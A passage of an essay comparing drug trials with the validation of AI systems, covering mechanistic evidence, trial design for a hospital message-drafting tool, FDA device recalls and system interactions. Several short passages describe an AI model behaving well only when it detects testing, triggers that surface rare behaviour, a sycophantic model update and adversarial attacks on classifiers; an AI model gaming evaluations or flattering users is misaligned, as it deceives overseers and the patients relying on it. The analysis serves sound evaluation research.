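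Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, uses the heart drugs to argue that trials are better evidence than mechanisms. Bennett Holman argues that the case mostly shows the influence of drug companies, which profited from the drugs' wide use. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out both readings. They are compatible, because an attractive but incomplete explanation is easier for companies to promote. On either reading, it took a trial that counted deaths to show whether the drugs were safe.

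### How often promising drugs fail

Only about 10% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval. Companies start these trials with some reason to think the drug will work, often a theory about its target and good results in animals. They abandon some drugs because they turn out to be toxic or unprofitable, but the failures still show how unreliable the evidence from before human trials usually is.

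Some of that evidence is much better than the rest. Teslo's example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after the menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries causes similar bone loss, and drugs that help these rats tend to help people. Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with an average of about 57.8% for all diseases. Drug developers still run these trials, which typically cost $500 million to $1 billion and follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years because fractures are rare.

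Human genetics can also help researchers choose a target. If people born with a weakened version of a protein are less likely to get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent the disease. Inheritance somewhat resembles randomisation, because chance largely decides which version of a gene a child gets from each parent. Researchers used genetic evidence to identify PCSK9, a protein that affects cholesterol, as a target, and drugs that block it are now in use.

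Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimated that drug mechanisms with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to approval as those without it. The advantage grew with researchers' confidence that they had the right gene, but hardly depended on how strongly the gene variant affected the disease. This makes sense, because a drug can affect a protein much more strongly than a common gene variant does.

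The size of the advantage is uncertain. *ct-validation* repeated the analysis and got 2.63. Replacing the genetic data with open data barely changed the figure (2.65), but replacing the trial records with a combined set of open records reduced it to 1.60. Replacing both gave 1.52. A different open collection of trial records gave 2.92. So the estimate depends heavily on which trials researchers count and how they record the outcomes.

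If 8% of drugs without genetic support succeeded, about 21% of those with support would succeed under the higher estimate, and about 12% under the lowest. Either improvement would be worth a lot to a company, but most of the supported drugs would still fail.

These studies also cover drugs that companies had already tested, often for reasons unrelated to genetics. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore warns that nobody yet knows how much choosing targets by their genetics would raise the odds of success. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* provides some evidence that genetic support helps, since it found that trials that stopped early were less likely to have it (odds ratio 0.73).

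### Doses, combinations and untested patients

A trial shows what a drug did, on average, at the doses tested and in the patients who took part, but doctors also need to know how it will work in other patients. Wilde gives the example of benoxaprofen, which relieved muscle and joint pain in trials but turned out not to be effective for an older group of patients. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that applying a result to new patients always requires further assumptions that need defending. Mark Petticrew and Iain Chalmers reply that if good trials on varied patients agree, doctors should presume that the result applies more widely. Cartwright calls this "default-based medicine".

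Knowledge of mechanisms can make it safer to assume that a drug will work in cases its trials didn't cover. The FDA sometimes accepts that a drug works in children without a new effectiveness trial if the disease progresses similarly in children and adults and their bodies handle and respond to the drug similarly. It can also accept a new dose or form of a drug if the amount in the blood over time is similar. The company may still have to supply new safety data.

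Knowing how drugs work also helps predict their interactions. Zittrain points out that the number of tests needed to find harmful combinations grows exponentially with the number of drugs. Twenty drugs form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. Nobody can test them all, so doctors often discover interactions only after the drugs are on the market. But if pharmacologists know that one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down another, they can predict that the second will build up in the blood.

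These predictions mostly rely on knowing what the body does to the drug, such as absorbing it and breaking it down. Researchers can know this in detail without knowing how the drug relieves the disease. They may therefore understand a drug with an unknown mechanism quite well in the ways that matter for choosing a dose.

In a few cases, mechanistic knowledge can take the place of a conventional trial. Biosimilars are near copies of complex drugs made from living cells. Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi argue in *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (Petrie-Flom Center) that laboratory comparisons with the original can make a new trial of effectiveness unnecessary. Niazi develops biological drugs, so he has an interest in the question, but the argument is sound for biosimilars because earlier trials have shown that the original works. Epstein and Niazi would still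 require a trial for an Alzheimer's drug with a target that nobody has tried in people.

Some treatments are for so few patients that a randomised trial is impossible. In February 2026 the FDA proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework for gene therapies tailored to individuals. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), developers would have to identify the specific abnormality behind the disease and design a therapy that acts directly on it. The mechanism plays an unusually large role here, but the FDA still asks for clinical data on safety and effectiveness in its *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026).

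### Does establishing a cause require a mechanism?

Evidence-based medicine began in the early 1990s as a movement against treatment based on the authority of senior doctors. Its supporters rank kinds of evidence, with reviews of several randomised trials at the top, then single trials, then studies that observe patients without assigning treatments. Reasoning from mechanisms comes near the bottom. Howick gives bloodletting and the advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs as examples of mistakes it led doctors to make. The philosopher Miriam Solomon says such mistakes are easy to make because accounts of mechanisms usually have gaps but read like complete stories.

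Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a different view in 2007. According to the **Russo–Williamson thesis**, establishing that A causes B in medicine normally requires establishing both that A and B are suitably correlated and that a mechanism linking them can account for the correlation. The University of Kent notes that the thesis is about how people come to know about causes, not what causation is.

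The main argument for it is that correlations can arise from causes such as chance, bias or a common cause, and evidence of a mechanism helps to exclude these. Wilde's example is a review of trials in which homeopathic remedies did better than placebos. Few scientists concluded that the remedies worked, because no known mechanism could explain how they would. The FDA's point about prior probability also helps explain their reaction. If a treatment is very unlikely to work, even a positive result is more likely to come from a flaw shared by the trials, or from many failed trials going unpublished, than from the treatment working. On this view, a mechanism makes a causal claim more credible but isn't required.

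Smoking is the best-known counterexample to the thesis. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded, mainly from population studies, that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody had yet confirmed how smoke produces tumours. The College had considered whether an inherited trait might cause both smoking and cancer, and judged this a worse explanation of the evidence.

Defenders of the thesis could say that the cause was not yet established in 1962, but this seems too strict, since the College was confident enough to recommend public education and restrictions on smoking. They could also say that the population studies were themselves evidence that some mechanism existed, even if its details were unknown. The philosopher Donald Gillies prefers to weaken the thesis to require only that the mechanism be plausible given existing knowledge.

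The second defence also applies to modafinil. A good randomised trial rules out most other explanations of a correlation, so it is evidence that the drug works through some mechanism. But if a trial can establish both the correlation and the existence of a mechanism, the thesis requires little that a supporter of trials would reject. The practical disagreement is about whether reviewers should also examine laboratory and other mechanistic studies, and how much weight to give them.

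### The charge of bias

Williamson and others developed the thesis into Evidential Pluralism, which says that reviewers should examine mechanistic studies alongside trials. Critics fear that this would let in weaker evidence and give drug companies more to manipulate. Andreoletti and Teira add that a simple rule, such as approving a drug after two positive trials, is harder to manipulate than a judgement about many kinds of evidence. Sung and Holman cite the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which its maker later abandoned. The FDA had granted it accelerated approval largely on mechanistic evidence that Sung and Holman consider weak.

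Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, reply that ranking "mechanistic studies" below trials is a category error, because a mechanistic study can be a laboratory experiment, a computer model or even a randomised trial. Reviewers can check each for bias with methods suited to its design. They also argue that reviewers who must consider all the relevant studies have less opportunity to pick the ones they like.

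Jones and colleagues would also demand more before calling a treatment effective. They would require reviewers to be confident that it works and that further research won't overturn that conclusion. As a model for such reviews, they point to the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which combines several kinds of evidence under strict procedures and conflict-of-interest rules.

Their most persuasive argument is that trials and mechanistic studies tend to go wrong in different ways, so each can expose errors in the other. A trial would have revealed the heart drugs' harm however convincing the theory was, and knowledge of chemistry gives people a reason to doubt a favourable review of homeopathy. But this works only if the errors are independent. Jones and colleagues say that mechanistic studies are often free of industry funding. But when one company pays for both the laboratory work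 and the trial, the two may be biased in the same direction, and a reviewer who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident.

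## Where the comparison with clinical trials holds and fails

Doctors prescribe modafinil because trials have shown that it keeps people awake, although nobody can fully explain how. A hospital might likewise rely on an unexplained AI system if it did well in equally good trials. The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this in 2019.

### London's argument

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, set out London's reasoning. It begins with three weaknesses of medical knowledge:

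- It is associationist, meaning that it often records that a treatment and a recovery go together without showing what connects them.
- It is atheoretic, because the evidence that a treatment works does not depend on a theory of the disease.
- It is opaque, because nobody can follow everything that happens between taking a drug and getting better.

Trials can show that a drug is dependable even while all three weaknesses remain. Machine learning has the same weaknesses: a network learns statistical associations, nobody programs a theory of the subject into it, and nobody can follow how its weights produce an answer. London concludes that people should judge these systems as they judge drugs, by carefully testing their results.

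Medical history gives him some support. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking more tissue would prevent more recurrences. Trials eventually showed that patients survived just as long after less drastic operations. These trials overturned a persuasive explanation, as did the trials of the heart drugs that raised deaths.

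However, Ratti and Zuchowski accept that medicine and machine learning could share these weaknesses and still need different remedies. Nothing about the three weaknesses guarantees that trials will overcome them, and people trust drug trials because experience has shown that they work. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore call the comparison a **generative analogy**, meaning that it suggests a method which must then be shown to work. In the 1950s, for example, the physicist George Gamow treated the link between DNA and proteins as a code that translates an alphabet of four letters into one of twenty, and biologists made progress by looking for the code. Lord Kelvin's comparison of atoms to vortices also suggested a programme of research, but one that was unsuccessful.

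### What a trial validates

A trial shows whether a drug works under particular conditions, not in general. London and Jonathan Kimmelman argued in 2015 that "drugs alone are not therapeutic agents", because a substance helps only at certain doses, in certain patients and for certain purposes. Researchers vary these conditions until they find the combination that best balances benefit and risk, and the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful. The full description of these conditions, called an **intervention ensemble**, covers the treatment (dose, timing, other drugs), the population (diagnosis, age, reasons not to prescribe) and the outcome (what researchers measured and for how long).

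Ratti and Zuchowski propose a "learning ensemble" for AI systems, drawing on guidelines for reporting trials and prediction models that involve AI.

| Dimension | What developers record | What a hospital would want to know about a drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Intended users, hardware and software, source and quality of the data | Did the model learn from messages like those the hospital receives? |
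| Performance | Results overall and for important groups, and the balance between kinds of error | How often does it omit an urgent warning, and for which patients? |
| Function | What the output is for, and evidence that it serves that purpose | Do better drafts lead to better care? |

A good record of this kind supports two separate conclusions. The first is that the system works where its developers tested it, which Ratti and Zuchowski call ensemble-reliability. The second, use-reliability, is that it will also work in a new place within the same boundaries.

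One of their examples shows why performance figures are not enough. In 2020 researchers reported that a model could detect cancer from traces of microbes in patients' tissue with 95% to 100% accuracy. They had classed 7.2% of the genetic sequences in their cancer data as non-human and matched them to a database of microbes. In 2023 another team showed the results were invalid. Microbe databases contain many mislabelled human sequences, and tumour DNA has so many mutations that it can look non-human. Some of the microbes the model relied on had never been found in people. The critics found the error by examining the data and using their knowledge of biology, without explaining how the model reached its answers.

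Another example is a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals usually sent them to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used these ratings to decide who needed intensive care could have turned away asthma patients who needed it. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a simpler model that people could read. Ratti and Zuchowski think the fault was in the tool's purpose. The data recorded the risk of death with current treatment, while the hospital needed the risk without it, and anyone could see this mismatch without examining the network's internals. That is true, but someone has to notice that treatment differs for asthma, and a readable model shows the link between asthma and low risk to people who had not thought to look for it.

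Ratti and Zuchowski go further and call transparency redundant, because their framework manages the risks of opacity without removing it. But the framework's components include explanation tools that can reveal when a network is relying on irrelevant parts of an image. Their examples are also all of ordinary mistakes. A learning ensemble could be complete in every dimension and still describe a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

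### A randomised trial of an AI tool

Randomisation works the same way for software as for drugs. Several hospitals could randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the drafting tool, then compare how their patients fare. They should randomise clinicians rather than individual messages, because a clinician who has seen the tool's drafts may start to write differently without them. The clinicians will know which group they are in, but the people who judge the outcomes don't have to know.

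The number of messages a trial needs depends on the smallest difference that matters. If clinicians working alone fail to give a proper warning in 4% of urgent messages, and the tool would reduce this to 3%, the trial needs about 5,300 urgent messages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A hospital that receives 300 messages a day, 2% of them urgent, would take nearly five years to collect enough for both groups. Ten such hospitals could do it in six months, or somewhat longer if results tend to be similar across messages handled by the same clinician.

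The trial measures the care patients receive, including drafts that clinicians correct and errors they overlook. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) disagrees with much of London's argument but credits him with insisting on this. A more accurate diagnosis does not always lead to better health, so a trial has to measure what happens to patients. A test of the model alone could miss effects like the one in the experiment where consultants did worse on a management problem with AI than without it.

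Developers often provide much less. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. For most of them, neither the official summary nor a published paper described a study design. Most of the reported designs were retrospective, meaning that researchers used existing records instead of following new patients.

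A successful trial may also leave patients without the reasons they want. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) considers a system that advises a woman with breast cancer to have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it ranked this treatment above the others. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but thinks patients and doctors who decide together need an explanation as well.

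But the patient needs a reason for the operation, and that reason may come from outside the network. If trials have compared the operation with its alternatives, her doctor can explain the results and let her weigh them against her own values. Holm's objection is stronger when the system's recommendation is the only evidence for the choice. It hardly applies to the drafting tool, because clinicians can check a draft against what they know about the patient.

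### Watching devices after approval

AI devices need monitoring after approval at least as much as drugs do. But Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which the documents for only 9.0% of FDA-approved devices included a prospective study of performance after release. Some manufacturers may have run such studies without mentioning them in those documents.

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries in a database called MAUDE. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), MAUDE's reports on AI devices are often incomplete, vague or misleading. They leave out what may matter most, such as whether a model's training and validation data resembled the patients it is now used on. A report also depends on someone noticing the failure, which is unlikely when a drafting tool omits a warning.

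In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between evidence before approval and recalls afterwards. They followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them.

| Was there a study of clinical performance? | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
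| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were thus three times as likely to be recalled. Much of this gap may come from other differences between the devices. For instance, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. When Ren and colleagues allowed for such factors, they estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The uncertainty in each estimate is far larger than the difference between them.

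Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, since a manufacturer can recall a device only after somebody finds a fault. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found lower rates of recalls and reported harms for AI devices than for other devices cleared by the same route. That could mean AI devices are safer, or that people are worse at noticing when they fail.

Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 12 had problems with use, such as people not using the software as its manufacturer expected. This was the most common type of problem, followed by software faults, which affected 11. Inspecting a network would not reveal how hospital staff will use it, which is a good reason to study the device and its users together.

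### Where an AI system differs from a drug

A modafinil tablet sold today contains the same active substance as the tablets in the trials, but a developer can replace a language model overnight. The recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study had typically been authorised for 458 days before the recall, and by then a hospital's supplier might have changed its model several times. The hospital can deal with most of this by insisting on a fixed version and giving any new version to a random share of clinicians before everyone switches. The FDA may accept a new form of a drug if it produces similar levels in the blood, but nobody knows of a measurement inside a language model that would show that two versions will behave alike, so the hospital cannot safely skip the randomised test. The test also has to measure the right outcome, because a poor measure can favour a worse version, as users'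 approval did when it made OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update look good.

Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, while people use a general model for almost anything. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, argues that if a model has too many uses to test, its developer should narrow them. A drug company likewise can market a substance only for the diseases in which it has shown a benefit, even if it shows promise against others. A hospital can follow the same rule by letting a model only draft replies. The rule would not suit a public chatbot, whose users decide what to ask. Its developer can estimate an overall failure rate from a sample of real conversations, but the sample may miss serious failures in rare uses.

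Drug trials also benefit from the biology that patients share. Grote argues that this makes their results easier to apply elsewhere than those of an AI model's trial, since the model may perform differently in another hospital in the same city. Cameras, lighting and record-keeping may differ between hospitals. Grote's example is a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. It outperformed expert eye doctors on the data used in its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade.

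A hospital can make up for most of this difference by testing the drafting tool on its own messages before using it. The boundaries in a learning ensemble would help the hospital decide what to check. It needs to repeat the test when it changes its record system or begins to serve different patients. The difference is one of degree, because drug results do not always transfer either, as benoxaprofen's failure in older patients showed.

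A language model may recognise a test and behave better because of it, which a drug cannot do. A randomised trial in ordinary care largely avoids this problem, because the model is answering real patients through the software it will use afterwards. Nothing in its input has to reveal the trial, so researchers can blind the model to it, much as they blind patients to their treatment in a drug trial. Such a trial works for behaviour that occurs fairly often, but not for behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger.

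Deliberate attack is harder to deal with. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out that drug trials measure safety in patients and were not designed to find out how someone might use a drug as a weapon. With AI systems, people search for inputs that make them fail. Zittrain describes students at MIT who changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, yet Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a model turtle so that the classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle. Such inputs would almost never occur by chance, so testing a random sample of ordinary images doesn't show how easily an attacker could find one.

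The essay suggests treating attackers as the population in a trial. If 3,000 independent teams tried to get dangerous help from a model and all failed, the 3/n rule would put the success rate of similar teams below one in 1,000. At $1 million per team, the trial would cost $3 billion. The result would hold only if teams worked separately and their methods stayed the same. In practice, one team can publish a successful attack and everyone else can copy it. Bacteria pose a similar problem in medicine because they evolve resistance to antibiotics that did well in trials. Doctors respond by tracking resistance and holding some antibiotics in reserve. Since a trial before release cannot rule out later attacks, developers can similarly watch for new ones and restrict access to dangerous abilities.

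Copies of a model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same drafting tool, each on 300 messages a day, and 0.1% of drafts omit an urgent warning. If the omissions are independent, there will be about 300 a day, and the number will seldom be much higher or lower. But the same average could come from a shared fault that appears on one day in 1,000 and affects all 300,000 drafts that day. A trial lasting 300 days would have a 74% chance of missing the fault, however many messages it included.

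A drug can also harm many people before anyone notices, but patients start taking it at different times and their bodies react differently. Hospitals can limit the damage from a shared fault in an AI tool by introducing updates in stages, keeping a way to switch the tool off, and using a different model at some sites, though that model may have some of the same weaknesses. These steps don't make the trial any better at detecting the fault.

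### Do trials depend on a causal theory?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that the comparison with drugs misleads regulators. They hold that a test can support a prediction only if a causal theory connects what testers observe with what will happen later. American regulators, for example, crash cars at 56 km/h. A slower crash involves less deceleration and therefore, by Newton's second law, less force, so a car that protects its passengers at 56 km/h should also protect them at 40 km/h. Drug researchers also use theory when they scale a dose to a patient's weight and when they decide which kinds of patients a trial must include.

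Deep learning has no such theory, according to Stanovsky and colleagues. Nobody knows which features of an input a network responds to, or can therefore say which untested inputs are like the tested ones. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on six requests. The toy correctly refuses the three dangerous ones, but all three contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. The toy might have learned to refuse only requests containing that word, in which case it would answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that no benchmark of any size can currently show how a model will behave in future.

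This conclusion is too strong. The six requests are misleading because the regulator chose them badly. In a large random sample of what children say to the toy, dangerous requests without the word "help" would turn up about as often as they do in use. The regulator could then use sampling theory to calculate a limit on the failure rate from the number of failures, without a theory of how the toy works. Waymo's crash record is evidence that this can work for a system that uses neural networks, as long as conditions stay much the same.

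Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a benchmark may end up fitting the quirks of its questions, even when the questions are secret. This is a good objection to fixed benchmarks. A clinical trial avoids most of the problem by using new patients each time, and AI testers can likewise draw a fresh sample of questions for each version of a model.

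Drugs with unknown mechanisms also pose a problem for the argument. Doctors have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, though researchers still do not know for certain why it works. Knowing a patient's weight may help to set the dose, but the evidence that a drug helps comes from trials. Stanovsky and colleagues cite thalidomide as a failure of regulation. After the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, American regulators demanded more rigorous trials, stricter safety tests and proof that drugs were safe and effective, but they did not require companies to explain how their drugs worked.

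Stanovsky and colleagues say that regulation should rest on the best causal theory available, even if it is incomplete. They accept that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. The difference between drugs and AI is therefore largely one of degree. Developers know a few useful things about networks, for example that they often do worse on inputs unlike their training data. From this, a hospital can infer that it should test messages in Spanish separately.

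Medicine still has a far stronger basis for generalising beyond the cases it has tested, because pharmacologists often know how the body handles a drug even when they cannot explain its benefit. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what makes a language model treat two messages as similar. Stanovsky and colleagues are right on this point, and better knowledge of mechanisms could help considerably. Researchers would only need to know which changes to a message are likely to affect the answer, not explain everything a model does.

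Stanovsky and colleagues propose dividing uses into two tiers. In high-risk uses, a person would have to oversee and answer for every decision, however well the model had done on benchmarks. In low-risk uses, such as games and spam filters, the system would carry a warning label describing how it can fail. The high-risk rule would presumably exclude driverless taxis, although Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It also relies on human oversight, which itself needs testing, since the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment sent many faulty drafts unedited. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that overseers may approve whatever a model suggests, and they call for research on how to prevent this. That research would have to measure how people and models perform together, much as a trial does.

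### Unexplained systems that interact

A system that passes its own trial may still cause trouble when it meets another. This is one of Zittrain's main worries about intellectual debt. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen heard that an ordinary used book about flies was on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. He worked out that two sellers were using automatic pricing rules. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the price by

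0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $35 book passes $1.7 million after 46 rounds. Zittrain also mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped more than $1 trillion off American stock indices for 36 minutes.

The same could happen with several models in a hospital. Suppose a model that sorts messages by urgency did well in a trial in which clinicians wrote every reply. The hospital then introduces a second model to draft replies. The sorting model now processes conversations that contain the drafting model's calm, polite prose, and may rate worried patients as less urgent. Separate trials of the two models would not reveal this. The hospital could instead randomise clinics to use both models or neither, but the result would apply only to that pair, and ten systems form 45 pairs. When the systems belong to different companies, as the booksellers' did, there may be nobody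 able to run the trial.

Explaining each system separately would not necessarily help either. Both pricing rules were simple, and each seller could have described its own, but neither took into account how the two rules would interact. Pharmacologists can predict some drug interactions because they know which drugs depend on the same enzyme. The equivalent for software is knowing which systems read one another's output, and people can often find this out without looking inside any neural network.

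Zittrain's remedy begins with a "balance sheet" that shows where people are relying on answers they cannot explain, so that researchers know which explanations to look for first. For systems in wide public use, he suggests depositing copies of the data and algorithms where academics can study them. He would worry about a model that makes health recommendations but not one that invents pizza recipes. A hospital could start its own balance sheet by listing every model it uses, each model's inputs, and who or what acts on the output.
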